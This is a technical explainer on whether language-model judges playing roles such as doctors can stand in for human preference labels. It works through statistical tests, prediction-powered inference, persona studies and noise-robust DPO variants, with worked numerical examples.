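For example, three doctors and a model judge the same 100 pairs and must pick a winner in each. When the test excludes one doctor, the other two agree on 70 pairs. On those 70, only the excluded doctor agrees with them 14 times, only the model does 8 times, and the excluded doctor and the model make the same choice 48 times. On the 30 pairs where the other two doctors disagree, either choice matches exactly one of them, so the excluded doctor and the model do equally well. The model therefore does at least as well as the excluded doctor on 86 pairs, and the doctor does at least as well as the model on 92.

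The doctor leads by 0.06, with a standard error of 0.047. Calderon and colleagues use an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 for experts, and the lead is three standard errors below that, so the model beats the doctor. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, which they use for crowdworkers, the lead is less than one standard error below the limit and the model doesn't win. A model can therefore "beat" a doctor by being somewhat worse but much cheaper. The test is also most lenient where human expertise costs most, which a developer of medical software may not want. The developer should choose $\varepsilon$ before seeing the results and report it.

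Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models and ten datasets. The dataset closest to preference pairs was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations with chatbots, and it was the only one on which no model passed with any prompting method. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice 68% of the time, but without examples in its prompt it beat none of the three experts. This result is noisy because each comparison had only about two expert judgements, so excluding one expert usually left a single person to compare with. The models are also old, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation.

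Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under this test always gives the majority's answer. This suits a developer who wants one label per pair, but if doctors split 60–40, the judge would answer as if they all agreed.

### Testing without a fixed panel

The original test needs the same people to judge the whole sample, which is difficult when each doctor has only half an hour to spare. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) lets different people judge different pairs, as long as each pair gets at least three human judgements.

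The procedure draws a random set of pairs from the sample, allowing repeats, and picks three human judgements for each. It measures agreement within these panels using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, but allows more than two judges. It then replaces one judgement in every panel with the model's and measures agreement again. After several hundred repetitions, the model passes if agreement falls by no more than a permitted amount in at least 95% of them. With panels of three, the recommended limit is a 10% increase in disagreement. If the doctors' alpha is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so the permitted drop in alpha when the model replaces one doctor is 0.06.

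This allowance grows as people disagree more, and with enough disagreement even random labels can pass the test. In simulations, this began to happen when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. For two evenly used options, an alpha of 0.2 corresponds to 60% raw agreement. Most of their preference datasets fell below that threshold. Preferences between generated images, videos or voices had alphas of 0.01 to 0.12, while MultiPref, a set of text preferences, reached 0.28. A developer may therefore find that members of a profession agree too little for the test to be meaningful.

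The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best prompting method. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because a model with up to five attempts is more likely to pass by luck. Models that passed with 300 items often needed only about 100.

Omar and colleagues also tested whether a model that passes overall passes for each demographic group. On conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed when the panels mixed all raters. When each panel came from a single demographic group, only one model passed in all 13 groups, and the other three failed for Latinx raters. A failure can result from too little data as well as from poor agreement, so it doesn't prove that a model misrepresents the group. Still, passing with mixed panels gives no assurance about Latinx raters, and the same problem could arise for rural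 doctors in a sample of mostly hospital doctors.

Neither study tested whether a role prompt helps. A developer can find out by running the test on labels from the "doctor" judge and then on labels from the same judge without a persona. If both sets pass by similar margins, the role prompt added no measurable benefit.

### Three kinds of validity

A set of labels can be adequate for one purpose and useless for another. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, distinguish three kinds of validity for simulated survey respondents:

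- Predictive validity is the match between each simulated answer and the answer of the real person it stands for.
- Distributional validity is the match between the overall distributions of answers, including their average and spread.
- Substantive validity is the preservation of relationships that an analysis depends on, such as a difference between age groups.

Their framework concerns surveys, but it carries over to preference data:

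| Use of the preference data | Validity it needs | What to compare with the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Training a reward model, or a language model with DPO, on labels for individual pairs | Predictive | The choice on each pair |
| Estimating how often doctors prefer short advice, or how divided they are | Distributional | The share choosing each option and the spread between doctors |
| Deciding whether doctors need a separate reward model | Substantive | The difference between doctors' and other users' choices |
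| Ranking several chatbots for doctors | Substantive | The order and the gaps between the chatbots |

Training usually needs predictive validity because the loss uses each pair separately. If the reward model should also reflect disagreement, each pair needs several labels in the right proportions. A developer who only wants to drop the worst of four chatbots can accept many wrong labels as long as they don't favour one chatbot, as with the simulated users in PRISM-X.

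D'Ecclesiis and colleagues show that the three kinds can diverge in the same data. They gave four language models the profiles of more than 10,000 Europeans and compared the models' answers about artificial intelligence with those people's own answers. On general attitudes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individuals best, with a correlation of 0.40 against 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini. But Claude's answers had only 54% of the spread in people's real answers, while GPT-4.1 mini's had 85%. Which model is better therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to predict individuals or describe the range of opinion.

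Grok 4.1 Fast's answers on the same questions varied a third more than people's did, and their average was too low. On specific uses of AI at work, such as monitoring employees, all four models underestimated support by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a four-point scale. On the more general questions, several models still reproduced much of the order of age and education groups found in people's answers.

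For comparison, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues trained conventional statistical models on other respondents' answers. The best reached a correlation of 0.52 on general attitudes, so the profiles contained information that the language models did not use. A developer with a few thousand real choices made by doctors could run the same comparison, and might find that a small model trained on those choices predicts doctors' choices better than a large model prompted to act as a doctor.

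### How a few people compare with many personas

A small number of people can be more useful than any number of personas for estimating an average. In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) had six language models answer 15 questions from the World Values Survey, on topics such as household finances and the role of government. The models answered as people from Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and each persona had an age, sex, social class and education. The researchers estimated the population's mean answer to each question.

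They then drew random samples of real respondents and counted how often the sample's average was closer to the population's mean than the synthetic average was:

| Respondents in the human sample | Human average closer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | over 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

The average of two respondents was closer to the population's mean than the models' estimates were more than half the time. But an average of two people still typically misses that mean by a large part of the spread between individuals, so the result mainly shows how far off the models were. Generating more personas wouldn't have helped, because they would have had the same bias.

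The models' errors probably varied from question to question. If answers followed a normal distribution and every synthetic average were off by 0.6 standard deviations, one respondent's answer would be closer to the true average than the synthetic one about 45% of the time, and the average of two respondents about 60% of the time, near the observed figures. But the average of 16 respondents would be closer about 98% of the time, well above what Ivetta and colleagues found. The models must have been fairly accurate on some questions, but a developer could identify those questions only by asking people.

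In preference data, the equivalent of these means is the share of a profession that prefers one kind of answer. The study concerned one average at a time, so it doesn't show that two doctors could supply better labels for 10,000 different pairs.

### Prediction-powered inference

A developer who has both synthetic labels and a human sample doesn't have to choose between them. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human sample to measure the model's average error and then subtracts it. Let $f_i$ be the model's label for pair $i$ and $h_i$ the human label. With $N$ synthetic labels and $n$ human checks, the estimate is

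$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the model's mean over all the pairs and the second is the mean human-minus-model difference on the sample. The approximate standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h - f)}{n}}$$

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, each with a short answer and a long one, and wants to know how often doctors prefer the long answer. A judge prompted to play a doctor chooses it in 75% of the pairs. The standard error is only 0.4 percentage points because there are so many labels, but it does not account for the judge's bias.

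Doctors then check a random 200 pairs. In 40 of them, the judge chose the long answer and the doctors chose the short one, so the label is too high. In 10 they chose the reverse, so it is too low. The mean difference is $(10 - 40)/200$, or −15 points, so the corrected estimate is 60%. The variance of the differences is $50/200 - 0.15^2 = 0.2275$, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points. The 200 human labels alone would also have given 60%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so the 10,000 synthetic labels made the estimate barely more precise.

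The outcome is very different if only 8 labels in the sample are too high and 2 too low:

| | 40 too high, 10 too low | 8 too high, 2 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judge and doctors | 75% | 95% |
| Corrected estimate | 60% | 72% |
| Standard error with the synthetic labels | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard error from the human sample alone | 3.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Human labels needed for the same precision without the model | About 208 | About 760 |

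The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how much the differences between the judge's labels and the human labels vary from pair to pair. A consistent bias has little effect on precision because the correction removes it, but errors in both directions add noise.

Weak labels can make the estimate worse. If errors in the two directions are equally common, the variance of the differences equals the error rate. The variance of the human labels is at most 0.25, so the formula is less precise than the human sample alone once more than a quarter of the synthetic labels are wrong. If the two sets of labels agreed on 68% of 200 pairs and choices were evenly divided, the standard error would be 4.0 points with the synthetic labels and 3.5 without them.

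A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the model's labels a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j\right)$$

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight depends on how closely the human and synthetic labels vary together. In the first example it is about 0.5, which lowers the standard error to 3.1 points, so the 200 checks give the same precision as about 255 would without the model. With 68% agreement and evenly divided choices, they give the precision of about 230. Labels of that quality are worth using if they already exist, but a developer could get the same benefit by asking for 30 more human judgements.

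The method works only if the checked pairs are a random sample of all the pairs, or if the developer knows each pair's chance of selection. The standard error accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of pairs. If the same three doctors judged all 200 pairs, the estimate describes the preferences of those three, and recruiting others could change it.

### Correcting estimates for groups

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) extends the correction to groups that disagree. It estimates a separate mean for each group by comparing the model's labels with those of people in that group. Uniform random sampling gives small groups few human checks, so their estimates are imprecise. The method therefore starts with a random sample, uses people's demographics to predict where the model's errors are largest, and spends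 more of the remaining budget on those groups. To keep the estimates unbiased, it gives less weight to ratings that had a higher chance of selection.

They tested this on people's ratings of how polite emails were and how offensive Reddit comments were. Each task had 1,000 ratings, of which the methods could use 200 as human checks. Mehrotra and colleagues treated the mean of all the ratings from a group as its true value and repeated the experiment 20 times. These are GPT-5.2's results on offensiveness, averaged over three age groups except in the last column:

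| Method | Average error | 95% intervals containing the true mean | Error for people aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20.1 points | 12% | 27.9 points |
| Persona in the prompt | 19.7 points | 13% | 28.4 points |
| Human-rated examples in the prompt | 14.2 points | 53% | 24.5 points |
| Correction with uniform sampling | 3.9 points | 95% | 5.6 points |
| Correction with extra checks for difficult groups | 6.0 points | 95% | 5.2 points |

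Describing the rater to the model hardly changed the error, but correcting the estimates with 200 human ratings removed most of it. The uncorrected intervals usually missed the true mean because they were narrow and centred on the wrong value. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for politeness, where the average error was 7.0 points with a persona and 6.4 with uniform sampling and correction.

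The evidence for directing checks to difficult groups is less convincing. On offensiveness, doing so lowered the error for people aged 50 and over by only 0.4 points, while the error for those aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points. On politeness, the older group's error fell from 13.6 to 11.2 points, with an average of about 12 checks instead of 9. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help poorly modelled groups and don't claim that it improves the average. The method also depends on the model's errors differing between groups. They found no reliable differences on two further datasets, on irony and hate speech, and concluded that the method would have no advantage there. A developer can use the first random sample to check for such differences before deciding where to direct the remaining checks.

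Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that persona prompting "is not a reliable method", and their results for eight models support this. Compared with a plain prompt, a demographic persona lowered the average error in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task and raised it in the other 10. On offensiveness, a persona raised Claude Haiku 4.5's error from 28.9 to 48.4 points, while human-rated examples in the prompt lowered it to 5.3. On politeness, a persona lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's error from 12.0 to 6.6 points. Only a comparison with human ratings could show which personas had helped.

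### Correct averages and incorrect labels

Correcting an average does not correct the labels behind it. In the first example, the developer learns that doctors prefer the long answer in about 60% of the pairs rather than 75%. If the sample is typical, about 2,000 of the 10,000 labels wrongly favour the long answer and 500 wrongly favour the short one. The calculation doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so all 2,500 errors stay in the training data.

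Adjusting the labels to fit the corrected average could make them worse. To get from 75% to 60%, the developer would have to switch 1,500 of the 7,500 labels that favour the long answer. Of those 7,500, 2,000 are wrong, so switching 1,500 at random would correct about 400 labels and make about 1,100 correct ones wrong. The dataset would then have the right average, but the number of wrong labels would rise from 2,500 to about 3,200.

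## Training on labels that are partly wrong

The effect of wrong labels on a reward model depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many. If 2,500 of a developer's 10,000 "doctor" labels are wrong, a reward model trained on all 10,000 may still rank most responses as doctors would, or it may consistently rank them in the opposite order.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that each label flips with probability $e$, whatever the two responses contain. If a share $p$ of doctors prefers response A, the share of labels that favour A is

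$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With $p$ at 0.7 and $e$ at 0.3, this gives 0.58, so most labels still favour A. The order stays the same for any $e$ below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 the order reverses. With $e$ at 0.6, for example, only 46% of the labels favour A.

In this example, random errors reduce the best-fitting gap between the scores from 0.85 to 0.32, and detecting the majority with the same confidence takes about seven times as many labels. Synthetic labels are cheap, so a developer can often afford the extra ones, but they compensate for the errors only if those errors are independent.

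Systematic errors depend on what the responses contain. In the earlier check of 200 pairs, the judge chose the long answer in 40 of the 80 pairs where doctors chose the short one, but chose the short answer in only 10 of the 120 where doctors chose the long one. The labels therefore flip 50% of the time in one direction and 8.3% in the other. Suppose these rates apply to a pair for which 35% of doctors prefer the long answer. The share of labels that favour it is then

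$$0.35 \times 0.917 + 0.65 \times 0.5 = 0.646$$

The label errors have turned a 65% majority for the short answer into a 65% majority for the long one. Random flips at the same overall rate of 25% would have raised the long answer's share only to 42.5%, leaving the short answer ahead. More data does not help either. If a judge always picks formal prose when it stands in for academics, a reward model trained on its labels will favour formal prose however large the dataset is.

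Correcting for random errors can make a systematic error worse. Solving the first formula for $p$ gives $(p'-e)/(1-2e)$, which recovers 0.7 from 0.58. A developer who knows only that 25% of the labels are wrong might apply this correction to the 64.6% and conclude that 79% of doctors prefer the long answer, when the true figure is 35%.

### Synthetic users that teach a model to infer preferences

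The strongest case for synthetic preferences comes from a method that doesn't need them to represent any community accurately. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to adapt its answers to a user after seeing a few of that user's choices. The main experiment used everyday requests, such as one for a family-night film, and 1,500 personas that each started from an age, a gender and a location.

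The synthetic users had to be varied, but ten answers by the same model to one question were nearly identical in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. Singh and colleagues therefore had a model first list different viewpoints on each question, then write a separate answer from each. For someone learning to cook, the viewpoints included watching videos, using a recipe book and taking a class. With several models writing the answers, the average similarity fell to 0.71.

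Each user's preferences also had to be consistent. A short persona leaves most preferences open, so a judge might choose vegan recipes for a user in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. To prevent this, a model such as GPT-4o first labelled the pairs for which the persona description implied a choice. For each of the others, it picked a response at random and added a detail to the description that would lead a judge to the same choice. A judge then relabelled the pairs using the finished description, and the researchers discarded any label that changed with the order of the responses.

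In a test of the effect, GPT-4o labeled the same pairs ten times. The entropy of the labels, a measure of their unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 after the descriptions were extended, equivalent to a change from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split.

Singh and colleagues are partly right that the random picks keep the personas from merely repeating the language model's stereotypes. A random pick may give a user a taste for independent films, but GPT-4o still predicts what such a person would choose on the next question. If it wrongly predicts that people with this taste also prefer long answers, the trained model can learn the same connection.

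In training, each user is a separate task. The model receives up to eight of the user's labelled pairs, $D_u$, and learns to favour the right response in another pair from the same user. The loss is that of IPO, a relative of DPO:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, D_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, D_u)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, D_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, D_u)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

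IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the two responses, whereas DPO always rewards a wider one. The important addition is $D_u$, the user's earlier choices, because two users can label the same pair in opposite ways and the model can only get both right by using those choices.

When the model is in use, $D_u$ contains the real person's choices. A family doctor who picks the short answer in most of the eight pairs has shown the model that preference directly, so the synthetic data only has to teach the model how to use such choices. A reward model trained on mistaken "doctor" labels would repeat the mistake for every doctor, but an FSPO model could adjust to each one, as long as some of the synthetic users it was trained on liked short answers.

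### FSPO's test with 50 people

On synthetic users, GPT-4o read the persona and compared each model's answers with those of the original Llama model:

| Model | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
| IPO without information about the user | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user before it answers | 90.3% |
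| Original model with the full persona in the prompt | 90.9% |

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online research platform, evenly split across genders and continents. Each person chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and the model used these choices as its examples. For 11 more questions, the participant saw FSPO's personalised answer and one from a baseline model in random order. The researchers kept the answers similar in length, formatting and number of viewpoints so that differences in these wouldn't sway the participants.

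Participants preferred FSPO in 68.2% of comparisons with the original model and 72.3% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned to imitate the synthetic answers. The reported p-value of about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ seems to have been calculated as if every choice were independent, although each person made 11. But the preference for FSPO's answers would be statistically significant even if the 50 participants had supplied only 50 independent choices, since 68.2% would still be 2.6 standard errors above chance.

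It is less certain that participants preferred FSPO's answers because of the personalisation. On synthetic users, IPO with no information about the user won 72.4% of comparisons with the original model, so about two thirds of FSPO's advantage there could come from tastes the users shared. The human study didn't include the IPO model. It also didn't show participants answers adapted to someone else's choices, which would have tested the personalisation directly.

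Singh and colleagues also ran FSPO on PRISM's human preferences, where it predicted 82.8% of choices, compared with 61.7% for ordinary IPO. This is better evidence that a person's earlier choices help predict later ones, but because those preferences came from people, it doesn't show that the skill carries over from synthetic users. The main evidence for that is still the 50-person study, which covered everyday recommendations. Inferring from eight choices how a doctor weighs a drug's risks may be much harder.

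### When more personas stop helping

Using more personas doesn't necessarily improve the training data. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant that decides when to offer help without being asked. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each of 1,000 personas based on US census statistics. These simulated users' reactions to the assistant's suggestions produced about 100,000 training examples. An example might record that someone welcomes short reminders but not while cooking.

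Increasing the number of personas from 10 to 100 clearly improved the assistant's timing and the simulated users' ratings, but increasing it to 1,000 slightly lowered both. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the extra personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data. This would be expected if the same model writes every persona's reactions, and those reactions to interruptions change little with the persona's name and occupation.

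The results also depended on which model played the users. The assistant's decisions about when to interrupt matched the simulated user's in 87.5% of cases when GPT-4.1 played the user, 54.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40.4% with Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4.1 had generated the training data, so the assistant had probably learned some preferences particular to that model. The test can't show which of the three models most resembles people. If all of GPT-4.1's personas share an error, using 10,000 of them would not remove it.

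In a test with 34 people, participants read short stories about everyday situations and compared responses from a personalised assistant and an ordinary one. They chose the personalised assistant's response in 62% of comparisons. The responses were personalised for synthetic personas rather than for the participants, so the result doesn't show that the assistant had predicted what each participant wanted. Xuan and colleagues treat the figure as descriptive. They recommend simulation for early training and testing, but write that their results "do not support treating simulation as a substitute for real-user evaluation".

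### Robust forms of DPO

A developer who already has faulty labels can change the training method. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, developed DPO-PRO, which makes the model learn less from pairs on which the judge is unsure. The developer can ask the judge about each pair several times and record the share of answers, $q$, that favour the first response. DPO-PRO then replaces $q$ with the least favourable value within a certain distance:

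$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q\,(1-q)}$$

The sign is minus if the model in training already favours the first response and plus if it favours the second. The constant $\rho$ sets the distance, and $\hat p$ can't go below 0 or above 1. With $\rho$ at 0.1, the effect is as follows:

| Judge's answers for the first response | Value used once the model favours it | Best-fitting score gap with DPO | Best-fitting score gap with DPO-PRO |
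|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 39% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 70% | 56% | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 98% | 94% | 3.89 | 2.68 |

The model learns no preference from the 55% pair, because any lead for one response makes the loss push the other way. This helps against random errors, which tend to show up as inconsistent answers, but does very little about systematic ones. The judge in the ibuprofen example chose the long explanation 98 times out of 100, while only 30% of doctors did. DPO-PRO would lower the 98% to 94%. To stop the model from learning that preference, $\rho$ would have to be about 12, but Kim and colleagues tried values between 0.008 and 0.3.

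The method makes no difference when labels are assigned by construction. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on the same method, points out that $q$ is then always 0 or 1 and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. A developer can replace every 1 with, say, 0.95, but this treats the arbitrary "I love" labels in DSP exactly like the defensible ones.

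Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, using a reward model's preferences as the truth and flipping them at a known rate. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. DrDPO in the table is an earlier robust method, and the figures are win rates:

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
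| DrDPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho$ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |

DPO-PRO did worse than ordinary DPO when 30% of the labels were flipped and better when 60% were. But at 60% most of the labels are wrong, so its advantage comes from learning less from them. A developer who knew that 60% of the labels were flipped would do better to reverse them all.

The public-health experiment concerned a phone service that the non-profit ARMMAN runs for mothers. Health workers can call only 210 of 2,100 women each week. A language model turns an instruction, such as prioritising young mothers on low incomes, into a scoring formula that determines who gets a call. ChatGPT-4o-mini labelled 9,500 pairs of these formulas by comparing the calls each would lead to, and answered ten times per pair.

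Kim and colleagues scored the results against formulas written by people. With $\rho$ at 0.3, DPO-PRO scored about 6% higher than DPO on the original labels and 3% higher after the researchers flipped 30% of the labels. All the methods scored higher after the flips. The researchers suggest that the original labels were already unreliable, and that the extra noise kept the models from overfitting to them.

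In the workshop paper's version of the task, which used a larger model, flipping 30% of the labels raised DPO-PRO's win rate from 35.3% to 63.9% and lowered DPO's from 55.0% to 45.0%. Random errors shouldn't nearly double a model's win rate, so the result is weak evidence for the method. The experiments support robust DPO as a way to limit the damage from very noisy labels, but its benefit at moderate error rates is inconsistent.

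### Sending pairs to people

A developer can also replace some of the judge's labels with human ones. Suppose the judge gives mixed answers on 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs and is wrong on 40% of those. At the rates assumed earlier, having one doctor judge each of these pairs costs $25,000. If the doctors' answers count as correct, this fixes 800 labels, compared with 500 if the developer picked 2,000 pairs at random. Dong and colleagues' certainty filter would instead discard such pairs, losing some of the questions on which a profession's view is hardest to guess.

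Choosing pairs by uncertainty mainly removes random errors. The judge gave the same wrong answer every time on the other 1,700 mislabeled pairs, so this method would never send them to a doctor. The ibuprofen pair would probably be among them.

To find systematic errors, the developer has to choose which pairs to recheck based on where people disagreed with the labels. In the hypothetical check of DSP's Academy set, researchers disagreed with 10% of the labels on pairs with a Normal answer and 39% of those on pairs between two fields. If these rates hold for the whole set, 2,000 human judgements would fix about 200 labels in the first group or 780 in the second. The developer would need the human sample to find this difference, because labels assigned by construction come with no measure of uncertainty.

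People correct only the pairs they judge. With 7,500 pairs between fields, fixing 780 labels raises agreement in that group from 61% to about 71%, and the remaining errors are still biased in the same direction. If the doctors or researchers often give the same reason for their choices, such as a dislike of unnecessary detail, the developer can add it to the judge's instructions and relabel every pair, which can reduce a systematic error across the whole dataset. The developer should check the new labels on a fresh random sample, since the pairs sent to people are no longer typical.

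### A final stage of training on human judgements

Adding a small set of human labels to a large synthetic one has little effect. Suppose that, for one kind of pair, 65% of doctors prefer the short answer but only 35% of synthetic labels favour it. Adding 500 labels from doctors to 10,000 synthetic ones raises the share favouring the short answer from 35% to 36%. Each doctor's label would have to count more than 20 times as much as a synthetic one for the short answer to get a weighted majority.

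The alternative is to train on the synthetic labels first and then on the human labels alone. The loss in the last stage is smallest when the model gives the short answer a probability of 65%, whatever it learned from the synthetic labels. DSP's three training stages went in the opposite order, using human judgements of general quality before the role-prompted pairs.

A final stage of training on human labels can in principle correct both random and systematic errors, but a short run may correct them only partly, and a long one may fit the model to the peculiarities of a few doctors. The model also can't learn from the human labels about kinds of pairs they don't cover. The developer has to keep the human reference sample out of this stage so that it can still serve as a test.

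There is little direct evidence for this approach. Singh and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a synthetically trained model on real preferences as they become available, but they didn't test this. The closest experiment is by Xuan and colleagues, who built an assistant whose second stage adapts to one person's feedback without changing the model's parameters. Whenever the model writes a new response, this stage adds to its internal activations the difference between those for what the user asked for and those for responses the user rejected.

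Each of the 34 participants tried one of three versions of this assistant. Those whose assistant adapted gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction than those whose assistant stayed the same. Because each group had only about 11 people, Xuan and colleagues do not claim a general effect. In tests with simulated users and unfamiliar activities, adding the second stage to the first raised agreement on timing by 10 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

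Neither study compared a model trained on synthetic and then human preferences with one trained on the same human preferences alone. A developer with 500 doctors' judgements can make that comparison by testing both models on a separate set of pairs. If the model trained only on human preferences does as well, the synthetic labels didn't help.
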